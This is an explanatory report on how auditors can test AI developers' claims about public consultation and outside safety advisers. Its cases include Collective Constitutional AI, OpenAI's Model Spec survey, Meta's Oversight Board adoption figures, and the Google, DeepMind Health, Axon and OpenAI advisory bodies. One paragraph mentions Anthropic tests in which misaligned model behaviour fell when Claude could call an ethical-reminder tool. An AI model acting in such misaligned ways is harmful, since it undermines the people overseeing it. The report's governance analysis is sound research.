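| Invitations and responses | Whom the developer invited and who answered, by interest category | The developer can't say who took part |
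| Input log | Every submission, numbered and unedited | Submissions are missing, or only a summary survives |
| Options | The paper that went to the decision-makers, with the alternatives | The paper leaves out the main objection |
| Reasoned reply | A published answer to each main point, including the rejected ones | The developer thanks people but gives no reasons |
| Change | Old and new wording, with the number of the submission behind each change | Nobody can connect the changes to the submissions |
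| Later check | Evidence, at a date fixed in advance, that practice followed the new wording | Nobody looked, or the developer closed the item without meeting the agreed test |

A decision made before the input deadline is the worst of these failures, because the consultation couldn't have influenced it. A missing input log is nearly as bad, because an auditor then can't check whether the options paper or the published reply was fair.

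A developer can reject every suggestion and still pass if it gives its reasons, because a consultation isn't a vote. The auditor should report a low response from one group as a weakness, but treat it as a failure only if the developer made no real effort to reach that group. If the developer has to keep part of a reply secret, for instance because it describes how to get round a safeguard, it should say publicly that it withheld something and show the auditor the withheld part.

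The auditor also needs to know what the developer intended beforehand, as with Meta's responses to the Oversight Board. The developer should therefore give the auditor a dated copy of its planned decision before the consultation opens. This is easy, but the developer has little reason to volunteer it.

### The public constitution of 2023

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the exercise in enough detail for an auditor to trace most of the steps from public input to decisions.

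A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but not in race, which the company's tools didn't cover. The organisers screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without the screen had produced poor data. But the screen also removed some of the people who have no say in a technology that may still affect them.

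Participants voted on short statements through Polis, an online platform, and could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. Most of these removals were routine, but the moderators also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so. That statement expresses a view about how AI should behave, so a careful auditor would want to see a list of statements removed for such reasons.

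To choose among the rest, software sorted participants into two groups with similar opinions, A and B, and scored each statement:

Group-aware consensus = share of A that agrees × share of B that agrees

The cut-off was 0.723, which gave the public constitution 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. Suppose group A is twice the size of group B, and a statement has 95% support in A and 60% in B. Overall, 83% of participants support it, but it fails because its score is only 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right, since a large minority could block a statement. A small minority couldn't, because even if thirty disabled participants had all opposed a statement, they would have made little difference to either group's share.

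About half of the concepts in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, so they could attribute differences in behaviour to the text. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested and did about equally well at language and mathematics.

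This is a much better follow-up check than most consultations get. The evidence shows that the public's principles changed the model, but not that the model follows them, because the researchers had no direct measure of whether a model obeyed a given principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that this question was still open.

The team published the anonymised votes and its code, so anyone can recalculate which statements passed, although merging and rewording them took human judgement. The research affected Anthropic's products much less than it affected the experimental model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

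### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise on the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking, but didn't comment on the Model Spec itself.

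OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and reports that people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. The figure measures how well people's preferences matched an AI's reading of the document, not how many people approved of the rules. OpenAI concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected its reading. An auditor should also compare the figure with the score random rankings would get, which is 50% if agreement means putting pairs of answers in the same order.

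Staff and AI models turned the disagreements, which clustered around political, sexual and conspiracy-related content, into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest, and published reasons for not adopting proposals. It also weighed risks that individual rankings couldn't reveal, such as a permissive rule helping someone manipulate people on a large scale. Considering such risks seems a legitimate reason to overrule a survey, provided the developer states that reason.

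The survey had the least effect on the rules that matter most for safety. The Model Spec's rules have different levels of authority, and OpenAI says that the higher a rule's authority, the less likely OpenAI was to change it in response to the public. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the top levels contain the hard limits, including those meant to prevent catastrophes. A developer that cites this survey as public input into safety should therefore say which level of rule the public was able to change.

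OpenAI published the participants' responses, so outsiders can run their own analysis and compare it with the changes. But the company acknowledges as a limitation that it didn't ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. It could have checked this with little effort by asking even 100 of them.

The 2026 post also claims that many changes to the Model Spec since 2024 came from public feedback, through forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather public views. Employees approve the final text. Anyone can compare versions of the Model Spec because OpenAI publishes it, but to check why the text changed, an auditor would need a list that pairs each change with the feedback behind it. OpenAI has also released a set of tests for whether its models follow the Model Spec, which outsiders could rerun after a change to see whether it affected the models'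 behavior.

### Anthropic's dialogues of 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* announced discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company planned to talk to lawyers, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next. The announcement doesn't name the participants, and it doesn't include a log of their comments or a list of resulting changes.

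Anthropic traces one idea from an outside discussion to a tool it tested. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character, participants kept returning to how mentors can help people stick to their values under pressure. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. When Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision process in tests, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several measures. Anthropic hasn't yet worked out how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool.

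Anthropic says an outside conversation led to an experiment, but that doesn't show that outside input affected a decision. The company claims only that the dialogues "might inform" its work, and an auditor should hold it to no more than that. There may be a good reason to keep participants' names private, since a cleric might speak more freely that way. In that case, the company could ask each participant for permission to publish their name, or show the list only to the auditor.

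Anthropic also said it hoped outsiders would criticise documents like Claude's constitution. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues did so in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* and recommended that the company tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. A general invitation like this doesn't give critics a deadline or a right to an answer. An auditor can use their article as a test case by asking who at Anthropic read it, what they concluded and whether they replied.

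### Why the records are often thin

Some of the gaps have ordinary causes. Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people from AI companies and three outside experts. The company staff mostly approved of public participation but described it as expensive, unrewarded and not clearly anyone's responsibility. Projects tended to start when one team had a particular problem. Whoever ran a project probably keeps its records, which may be lost when that person leaves.

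Companies also had little reason to publish what they did. One interviewee thought the methods might count as intellectual property, and others worried about publicity. The interviewee who said that years of bad headlines hadn't hurt share prices also recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. An auditor might find no fault with an input log that contained only the second answer. Auditors should therefore ask both the developer and the contractor who ran the exercise for records of every round, including pilots and results the developer never used.

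General-purpose AI makes participation harder still. One interviewee described a public discussion of AI's benefits and harms that lacked focus and, in the company's view, had no useful impact. Another found that people gave much clearer feedback about a specific product. It makes sense to ask the public about a particular decision, such as whether a chatbot should discuss medication doses with teenagers. Input on a narrow question is also easier to trace to a decision, because the question has an identifiable answer.

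Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems are, and they predate both large surveys described above. But most of the interviewees were already interested in public participation and still struggled to give examples from their own companies, so practice elsewhere in the industry was probably no better.

### What an adoption rate can hide

A developer with good records may summarize them as the share of recommendations it adopted. The best-known figure of this kind comes from Meta's Oversight Board. Yoshino and Lemos report that, by the board's own count, Meta adopted roughly 75% of more than 300 recommendations "either whole or in part". The board's 2024 report gives 74% of 317, a figure that includes recommendations that are in progress or that Meta describes as work it already does. Its breakdown, from August 2025, is more useful than the total.

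| Status | Recommendations | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

Published information shows full implementation for fewer than one in five, and full or partial implementation for about a third. The first four rows add up to 77%, not 74%, and the whole column totals 315. These differences are small but are a reason to ask for the underlying list.

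People also tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat the figure. In an article on the board's later five-year report, Social Media Today wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations. A reader would be unlikely to guess that such a figure can include unfinished work and things Meta was already doing before the board recommended them.

The label on a single recommendation can mislead too. Meta publishes a log of its responses to each recommendation, which is more than most companies offer. The board wanted researchers who had used CrowdTangle, Meta's old tool for studying posts, to get access to its replacement within three weeks. It would count this as done when Meta supplied a list of those researchers and their waiting times, with at least 75% at three weeks or less. Meta opened a new application portal, refused to share the list on privacy grounds, and marked the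 item as implemented "in part" and "complete". Meta uses "complete" to mean that it has finished working on a recommendation, whether or not it met the board's test.

Another entry shows how hard it can be to assign credit. The board asked for figures on restricted accounts by region and country. Meta now publishes them for EU countries in its reports under the Digital Services Act. The board may have improved those reports, but the law would have required reports without it.

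An adoption rate also gives every recommendation equal weight and leaves out decisions on which nobody asked for advice. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the board made 17 recommendations about the overhaul that April. If Meta adopted all 17, the board's adoption rate would rise, even though the recommendations came three months after the main decision.

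Measured effects are better evidence. Meta used to remove more posts for the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", than for any other single word. After Meta relaxed the rule on the Oversight Board's advice, the board's own data team found a 19.5% increase in daily posts that used the word and had over 50,000 views. Other events could explain part of the rise, since the team compared two periods. But the board could check that something had changed without relying on Meta's word.

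### A worked example

Suppose an outside council makes 60 recommendations to an AI developer in two years, and the developer reports adopting 45 (75%). An auditor compares those 45 with the developer's dated plans and finds that 25 were already under way or scheduled. The developer changed another 12 so much that they no longer matched what the council had recommended. For example, the council asked for an outside test before every major release, and the developer set up a yearly survey of testers.

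45 − 25 − 12 = 8

Eight out of 60 is 13%, and these eight are the only recommendations that count as evidence of influence.

Before publishing the 13%, the auditor should check whether any recommendations were both already planned and changed beyond recognition, because the calculation subtracts those twice. If all 12 of the altered ones were also among the 25 already planned, 20 would remain, or 33%. The auditor should also check how far along the plans were, since "already planned" could mean anything from work that engineers had nearly finished to an idea on a list. If five of the 25 had no budget until the council backed them, the council deserves some credit for those, and the figure rises to 13 out of 60, or 22%. Where the evidence is unclear, it is better to publish a range and the reasons for it.

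Rewarding a high adoption rate would make matters worse. A council could reach 90% by finding out what the developer was already planning and recommending it, but one that pressed for costly changes would score lower, even if it achieved more.

Adoption rates can also understate influence. Suppose a product team plans a feature that copies people's voices, then drops it after an outside adviser warns them at an early meeting that fraudsters will use it. The council never has to make a recommendation, so the adoption rate leaves this case out, even though the warning may have prevented more harm than all the recommendations it counts.

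An auditor can look for such cases among withdrawn proposals, using meeting notes from before the withdrawal. The developer's word isn't enough, because companies often drop plans over cost, and listening to outsiders is a more flattering explanation. These cases should be reported alongside the adoption rate but not counted in it, because they were never among the 60 recommendations.

Teams sometimes drop a plan before proposing it because they expect the council to object. This may be a respected council's greatest influence, but it leaves almost no documents. Interviews with staff may uncover some of it. A council that everyone ignores leaves no such documents either, so the auditor can't treat their absence as a sign of influence.

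## Outside members without influence

A token member is an outside member whom the developer displays but who lacks the information, votes or standing to affect its decisions. For example, a developer can list an adviser on its website for years while ignoring her. Whether a member is a token depends on her position rather than her ability. A famous critic is a token if she first sees a release plan after the chief executive has approved it, but a retired nurse with no public profile may be effective if her colleagues change their minds when she objects.

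### How a seat loses its power

Seven arrangements can leave a member without influence. The developer need not intend any of them, but each usually leaves a trace.

| Arrangement | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| The developer picks agreeable people | No member had criticised the developer before joining, and no vote has ever split |
| Information arrives late or incomplete | Papers carry dates after the decision, or management refused members' requests for test results |
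| Members have no vote | The charter calls them advisers or observers, and the minutes say only that they "noted" a plan |
| Management controls the agenda | Every item came from management, and the year's largest releases never appeared |
| Confidentiality terms silence members | The agreement covers the members' own advice and has no end date |
| The member is isolated | One outsider sits among insiders, or the outsiders never meet without staff in the room |
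| Management can dissolve the body at will | The charter sets no notice period, or the developer closed an earlier body after a dispute |

Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. Some good committees rarely have split votes because members settle their differences beforehand. Confidentiality is often legitimate, since a member who sees an unreleased model shouldn't describe it to a journalist. A fairer question is whether she may say publicly that she disagreed, even if she can't say about what. Having a vote doesn't guarantee that a member has influence, because her vote can't change the result if the insiders hold a majority and vote together.

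Wade and Yokoi (2022), of the business school IMD, ask whether paid advisers will criticise the company that pays them. They also claim that no business can give a veto to a mostly external advisory board. That is too strong, since Meta has agreed to be bound by its Oversight Board on individual posts. But they describe a useful middle course at the drug company Merck. Its digital ethics panel has no veto, but the company's leaders must explain in writing any decision not to follow the panel's advice, which leaves a record.

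### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. She drew on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods and ranked forms of participation by how much power residents had over the result. The ladder has eight rungs in three groups:

- **Nonparticipation:** manipulation and therapy. Officials put residents on committees to educate them or win their support.
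- **Tokenism:** informing, consultation and placation. Residents receive information, then give their opinions, then get a few seats from which they can advise, but officials keep the right to decide.
- **Citizen power:** partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Residents negotiate decisions with officials, then hold the dominant say over a plan, then run the programme.

Placation is the rung that matters most here. In one of Arnstein's examples, officials picked a few poor residents for the board of a public agency. If these residents answered to no constituency and the established members held most of the seats, they were easily outvoted, so even voting members can be tokens. By this standard, an advisory council reaches placation at best, and four outsiders facing a bloc of five insiders rank no higher.

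Arnstein illustrated her argument with examples but didn't measure anything, and she admitted that she had simplified by treating the powerful and the powerless as two uniform groups. Tritter and McCallum objected in 2006 that her ladder makes power the only aim of participation, when people may also want better services or a chance to share what they know. The objection has some force for AI safety, because it isn't obvious that public control would produce a better decision than consultation when a committee has to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

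The ladder also measures the power of the people affected, so it doesn't suit expert advisers well. If a developer gave a panel of psychiatrists a veto over its chatbot, patients would stay on the same rung. An auditor can use the rungs to describe what a body's rules allow a group to do, without assuming that all bodies should be on the top rung.

### Tokens by number

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter used "token" in a different sense. *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (1977) draws on a field study of saleswomen in a large industrial company and classifies groups by their proportions. A uniform group has one kind of member. In a skewed group, the minority makes up no more than about 15%, and Kanter called these minority members tokens. In a tilted group, the minority is closer to 35%, which is enough to form alliances. A balanced group ranges from about 60:40 to an even split.

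Kanter described three effects of being a token member of a group. Tokens are more visible than other members, so they feel pressure over how they perform. The majority exaggerates its difference from them and becomes more united. It also stereotypes them, which limits them to a role. On a safety committee, the third effect might lead colleagues to ask a trade unionist about jobs but stop listening when she questions the cybersecurity tests.

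A Chinese ethics committee with seven members and one outsider would be 14% external, just inside Kanter's skewed range. With two outsiders, it would be 29% external. Kanter defines tokens by their share of the group, so a lone outsider who can veto a release is a token but has a great deal of influence. Three outsiders on the committee wouldn't be tokens by her definition, but they would have no influence if they never saw the test results.

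Kanter's account also applies unevenly to interest groups. She wrote mainly about sex, which people notice at once, whereas colleagues may forget that a quiet lawyer came from a consumer group. Janice Yoder argued in 1991 that Kanter had given too much weight to numbers and too little to status. In 1992, Christine Williams found that men in occupations such as nursing often gained from being rare, because others steered them towards promotion. So an eminent physicist may do well as the only academic on a committee, while the only warehouse worker may not.

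### Whether three is enough

Critical-mass researchers study how many minority members a group needs before those members influence it. In 2006, Kramer, Konrad and Erkut reported on interviews with 50 women directors, 12 chief executives and seven company secretaries at large American firms. Many said that one woman could contribute and two could support each other, but that with three or more, people stopped treating a woman's opinion as the "woman's view". These accounts were recollections, mostly from women who had sat on such boards, so they describe how the change felt but don't measure what the boards did.

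Torchia, Calabrò and Huse tested the idea on 317 Norwegian firms in *Women Directors on Corporate Boards* (2011). They compared boards with one, two, and at least three women, and used questionnaires to measure how far each firm had adopted new ways of organising its work. Only firms with at least three women on the board had significantly more of this organisational innovation. The number of women was linked to innovation through the board's work on strategy, which suggests that the women made a difference by taking part in that work rather than merely by being present.

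Joecks, Pull and Vetter (2013) studied 151 listed German firms and put the threshold at about 30% of the board. The two findings agree for a board of ten but not for one of twenty, where three women would be only 15%. Neither study is an experiment, so the explanation may be that innovative or profitable firms are more willing to appoint women.

The number three doesn't apply directly to safety bodies. The women in these studies were full directors, with votes, board papers and legal duties that an advisory council lacks. They also had their gender in common, whereas three outsiders from a union, a patient group and a university share only that they don't work for the developer. These outsiders may act together when management wants to skip an outside test, but the union's member could still be alone on a question about jobs.

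A small body therefore has to trade off breadth against critical mass. A nine-seat body with four outsiders from four interest categories looks broad, but each category has only one outside member. Giving two categories two seats each would strengthen both pairs but leave the other two categories out. Neither choice is always right, but Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s suggest that even a single ally helps. Participants judged the length of lines after a group of actors had given a wrong answer, and they went along with the group about a quarter as often when one other person answered correctly. Developers can easily offer some of this support by letting outside members meet without staff.

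### Lay members of research ethics boards

Research ethics boards are a closer comparison. Their nonscientist and unaffiliated members have a vote and receive the papers, so they start with more formal power and information than most advisers to AI companies.

Sengupta and Lo published interviews in 2003 with 32 nonaffiliated and nonscientist members of review boards at academic medical centres. Most were positive about the experience overall. They tended to see their job as looking after research participants, and spent much of their effort on making consent forms readable. Some said scientists on the board intimidated them or gave their comments little weight.

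Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 chairs, directors, administrators and members for his 2012 study, so it mostly reports how other people see community members. Boards had trouble finding and keeping these members and were unsure whom they represented. Some members contributed a lot and others hardly at all.

Lidz and colleagues (2012) recorded meetings at ten leading American medical centres rather than relying on interviews, which depend on memory and politeness. The people assigned to review a study did much of the talking, and community members were assigned reviews less often than other members. This is encouraging in one way, because a chair can change who presents a study much more easily than members' medical qualifications. An auditor of an AI developer should check who introduces each agenda item as well as who attends.

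None of the three studies can establish what a board would have decided without its lay members. If a lay member objects to a confusing sentence in a consent form and the board corrects it, she has had some influence, but a scientist might have caught the same sentence. The interviews suggest that lay members have more effect on how researchers explain a study than on whether it goes ahead. This has some value for patients who read the form, but it is much less influence than a say in which risks are acceptable.

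### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and closed it nine days later, before it had met. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) promised "diverse perspectives" on subjects such as facial recognition. Five of the eight members were academics. The others were a former diplomat who ran a think tank, the head of a start-up that worked in energy and defence, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

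One of the academics, Bryson (2019), recalls in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that Google told her it had looked for people who knew things the company didn't, and who would criticise forcefully but also listen. Nobody was there to represent a particular group. The members were to spend a full day testing a draft policy on face recognition, which she reckoned was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them. So even if all had gone well, the council would have had at most about four days to advise Google.

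Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned on 30 March, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) reports that by 1 April almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others in the industry had signed a letter against the council's make-up. The main complaint concerned James's comments about transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April Google added a note to its original post saying that the council "can't function as we wanted".

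The council had lost its standing, meaning people's willingness to accept it as a fair judge, because of Google's search for varied viewpoints. In Harrison and Klein's terms, Google had sought and achieved separation (differences of opinion). But Google chose every member itself, including one whom critics considered hostile to transgender people and immigrants. Neither group had chosen a member to answer her.

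A defender of the council could fairly reply that any body with real disagreement will include someone the staff dislike, and that leaving out conservatives would have lost the trust of other people. This is a reason to let several groups nominate members, so that no single choice looks like the company's endorsement. Google could also have replaced one member, or let the council meet and be judged on its work. Instead it closed the whole council by editing a blog post, which shows how little protection the six remaining members had, even though nobody had petitioned against them.

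### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind Health, a division of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, built Streams, an app that warned hospital staff about patients with signs of kidney injury. In 2016 the division appointed nine independent reviewers, chaired by the former British MP Julian Huppert. They had a budget and signed no confidentiality agreement. They hired a security firm to test the app and published two annual reports. In the first, in 2017, they criticised the unclear terms of DeepMind's original agreement to use patient data from the Royal Free hospital trust in London. In the second, in 2018, they pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its links with Google.

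Most of the arrangements that weaken an outside member's position did not apply to these reviewers, who could choose subjects, pay for evidence and publish criticism. In November 2018, however, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google and that the panel was unlikely to be the right structure for a global effort. The panel was wound down. Its members had no say in the move, although it concerned the relationship they had asked about a few months earlier. An auditor who examined the panel that summer could have rated it well on everything except who had the power to close it.

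### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the Taser maker, set up its AI ethics board in 2018. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board's influence for Axon's early decisions to keep face recognition off its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. The members knew they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before.

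In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on drones and robots. The nine members who later resigned describe what followed in a report with New York University's Policing Project (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023), in *Axon’s Project ION*). The board worked on the plan for more than a year. A subcommittee consulted Axon's staff, and the company agreed to pay for a review of research on Tasers and police violence. The board decided to consider only a small pilot in which a drone would replace a police officer's gun. It wrote safeguards for the pilot, assumed that Axon would adopt them all, and still voted 8–4 against going ahead. (Schuett and colleagues count eleven members, but the former members' own report gives twelve.)

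The review process was good by most measures. Less than three weeks later, after a gunman had killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced on 2 June 2022 that it was developing Taser drones for use in schools. The board had discussed that use briefly but never evaluated it, and Axon told the members of its plan shortly before announcing it. Barry Friedman, the chair, says in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board.

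Smith's defence, in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), was that the idea needed to be part of the public conversation about school safety. Axon's announcement, which UAS Vision reprinted, also disclosed that the board had reviewed police use of such drones and how the majority had voted. But a hurried reader might have assumed that the review covered schools.

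Wael Abd-Almageed, a board member, then told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. On Sunday 5 June Axon said it was pausing the project "in light of feedback" (Dastin and Dave, 2022, *Axon halts Taser drone work*). Only eight members had opposed the pilot, so at least one of the nine who left had voted for it. That member presumably objected to the plan for schools or to the way Axon had bypassed the board, rather than to every use of an armed drone.

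Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council that advises on a limited number of products each year. The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive led the new council, that the website had no public reports from the council, and that the old board's reports had disappeared from the site. Axon calls the council independent but declined to make its members available for interviews.

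### OpenAI's expert council

OpenAI introduced its council of eight outside experts on 14 October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states that the members advise and ask questions, while OpenAI remains "responsible for the decisions we make". Most members are university researchers in psychology, mental health or computing, and OpenAI chose them all, so the council brings in expertise but doesn't represent parents or teenagers.

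OpenAI reports that the council's experts had some influence. It consulted several of them before the council formally existed, and says they helped it decide which parental controls to build first and affected the tone of the messages that parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company worked with council experts on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. All of this comes from OpenAI, though it is specific enough for an auditor to check against drafts. This kind of influence resembles that of lay members on ethics boards, who found it easier to improve a form than to decide whether a study should happen.

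OpenAI handled a much larger decision differently. Hours after the company introduced the council, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic content. According to The Decoder, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report, he hadn't told his own staff beforehand, and the company's well-being advisers warned against the feature, using the phrase "sexy suicide coach". In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems, but despite the advisers' warning, it said the feature was still coming.

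Later that month OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists advisers among the objectors. Business Today (2026), citing the same Financial Times report, attributes the decision to concerns among employees and investors, and quotes OpenAI as saying the feature was "on hold". The council got the result it reportedly wanted, but nobody outside the company can tell whether its advice contributed.

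OpenAI held an in-person session with the members the week before it introduced them, so an auditor could check that day's agenda to see whether anyone mentioned erotic content. If nobody did, the council learned of the plan too late to influence the announcement. Internal papers from March might show whether staff or investors cited the experts' warning.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the council's eight original members, but a later version of OpenAI's page lists six, without Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, and doesn't explain the change. People leave councils because they are busy, because they disagree or because the company stops inviting them, so an auditor should ask Johansen and Przybylski directly why they are no longer listed.

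### Are advisory seats worthless?

Axon's board had no veto, but the company paused the drone project days after the announcement. The pause didn't end the project. Smith was soon trying to win teachers and policymakers over to armed drones, according to Friedman and colleagues, and in July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, which makes drones for police and military use. But Axon hadn't shipped a Taser drone to any customer, according to a company report cited by The Markup that September. Axon had originally promised a working demonstration by 2023, so the project probably lost some time.

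It is unclear how much of that delay the members caused. Friedman and colleagues say that Axon paused "in light of these resignations", but Axon mentioned only feedback, and many other people disliked the idea. Given the timing, the resignations probably helped. They also gave other critics an argument, since an Axon shareholder who later proposed stopping the drones cited the company's failure to consult the board.

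The board's earlier success lasted longer. Axon gave up face recognition in 2019 on the board's advice and began testing it on police cameras in Edmonton, Canada, only in December 2025, according to an Associated Press article in Sentinel Colorado. The board was not the only cause, because according to the same article, civil liberties groups and a wider debate about racial injustice also pushed companies away from the technology. Smith says the technology has become much more accurate since then, and Friedman wants to see the evidence. Still, a six-year delay is a substantial effect for a body that could only advise.

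A threat to resign works only if the members are well known enough for their departure to make news, they leave together, and they are free to explain why. Axon's members had signed confidentiality agreements that covered unannounced products, and they could publish their report because Axon had already made the drone plan public. If the company had gone ahead in secret, they could have resigned but not said why. The threat also works only once. After the resignations, Axon replaced the board with a council under one of its own executives.

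Advisory bodies can even do harm. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they rely on an ethics board to do it. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who worked with Axon's board, told The Markup that it was "very problematic" to depend on companies to set up such boards. His former colleague Ryan Calo thinks ethics needs the backing of law. They have good reason to think so, but outside members can still be useful without it. Axon's board members learned what the company was planning, slowed some of it and published safeguards that legislators can still use. But it would be wrong to count on outside members to stop a decision that the company badly wants to make.

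### Telling a token member from an effective one

Each of the following tests can make a token member look effective or an effective member look like a token one, so an auditor should apply several to the same member and look for agreement.

| Test | How it gives a false pass | How it gives a false fail |
|---|---|---|
| Did a dated plan change after she objected? | Management proposed something extreme so that it could retreat | She talked a manager out of the idea before anyone wrote it down |
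| Did she have the evidence before the decision? | The papers came on time but left out a failed safety test | An urgent fix left no time to consult anyone |
| Has she put a major item on the agenda? | Management let her raise it after the decision | Management had already raised everything she cared about |
| Does she speak on subjects outside her assigned specialty? | Colleagues let her talk and then ignore her | She settles most matters with the chair before the meeting |
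| Can she disagree in public? | The rules allow it, but she expects to lose her seat | She accepts secrecy and has strong influence in private |
| Did the last serious critic keep her seat? | The developer keeps one critic for display | The critic left for an unrelated job |

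## How auditors and regulators carry out the check

Most signs of a token member appear in papers, voting records and emails that only the developer holds. An auditor has to obtain these records, decide how many to read, and sign a conclusion. This conclusion, called assurance, states an independent examiner's level of confidence that a claim is true, based on the evidence examined. None of the AI laws compared earlier requires assurance about whose interests a safety body includes, so auditors have to adapt procedures from other kinds of audits.

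### Turning the claim into criteria

Suppose a developer claims on its website that "our safety governance reflects diverse external stakeholders" and hires an auditor to confirm it. The auditor can't test the claim as written because it is too vague.

A developer that makes claims about "our safety governance" has to name the body it means. It may have a broad council that gives advice and a narrow committee that decides on releases, and it will want the auditor to look at the council. The auditor should examine the committee, or examine both and report on them separately.

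The word "reflects" is the hardest to interpret because it could mean that people from outside the developer hold seats, or that decisions respond to what they say. Most readers would assume both, so the audit should cover both.

The developer in this example has a safety committee of nine voting members. Four are employees, two are academics, and the others come from a union, a consumer group and a patients' charity. The auditor and the developer agree on five criteria in writing before anyone opens a file:

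- Most voting members are independent of the developer.
- No interest category holds more than a third of the seats.
- Outside members receive the papers at least five working days before a decision.
- Independent members outnumber employees at every vote on a major release.
- Every recommendation from an outside member gets a written answer with reasons.

Three days or a cap of one half would also be defensible, provided the auditor publishes the choice and, as with the interest categories, makes it before seeing any results. Neither the developer nor its outside members should make the final decision, since both have reputations to protect.

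### Collecting the records

The auditor first requests the charter, including old versions, since a developer can rewrite a charter shortly before an audit. The auditor then requests the members' appointment letters, confidentiality agreements and declarations of interest, along with records of their fees and of the developer's payments to the members' employers. The auditor also needs a year of agendas, papers, attendance lists, minutes and votes.

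Electronic records are better evidence than the finished minutes because a document system logs when someone created the minutes and when each member first opened a paper. If the secretary wrote six months of minutes in the week after the audit began, those minutes are weak evidence of what happened. Developers may also withhold minutes because they contain legal advice. The auditor can accept a version with the advice removed, but it should still include the list of attendees and the votes.

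The charter sets a quorum of five, so the committee's four employees and one outsider could hold a valid meeting, and the employees could outvote the outsider 4–1. Independent members have a majority at a meeting only if enough of them attend.

### Choosing which decisions to examine

In the past year the committee made 46 decisions, six of them on major releases. The auditor should read the files on all six releases, because a random sample could easily miss the one that mattered. A sample is enough for the other 40, but its size makes a large difference. If N is the number of decisions, K the number with a fault and n the size of the sample, then:

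Chance of missing every fault = C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n decisions from N. Suppose outside members received late papers for four of the 40 decisions. An auditor who sampled ten decisions would miss all four about 30% of the time, and one who sampled 20 would miss them about 5% of the time. So if the auditor checks 20 and finds no late papers, it is unlikely that four or more of the 40 decisions had late papers, but one or two could easily have had them.

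The auditor has to draw the sample, since the formula doesn't apply if the developer's staff pick the files. The auditor also has to check the list of 46 against release notes and news reports, because the most revealing decision may be one that never reached the committee, as when Axon announced its school drones.

### Interviews and meetings

The auditor should interview members one at a time, without the developer's staff or lawyers in the room. The auditor asks each member the same questions, such as when they last received a paper too late to use it and what they wanted to discuss but couldn't. The auditor then compares the answers with the logs. If four members remember a long argument about a release and the minutes record only that the committee "noted" it, the minutes are probably incomplete.

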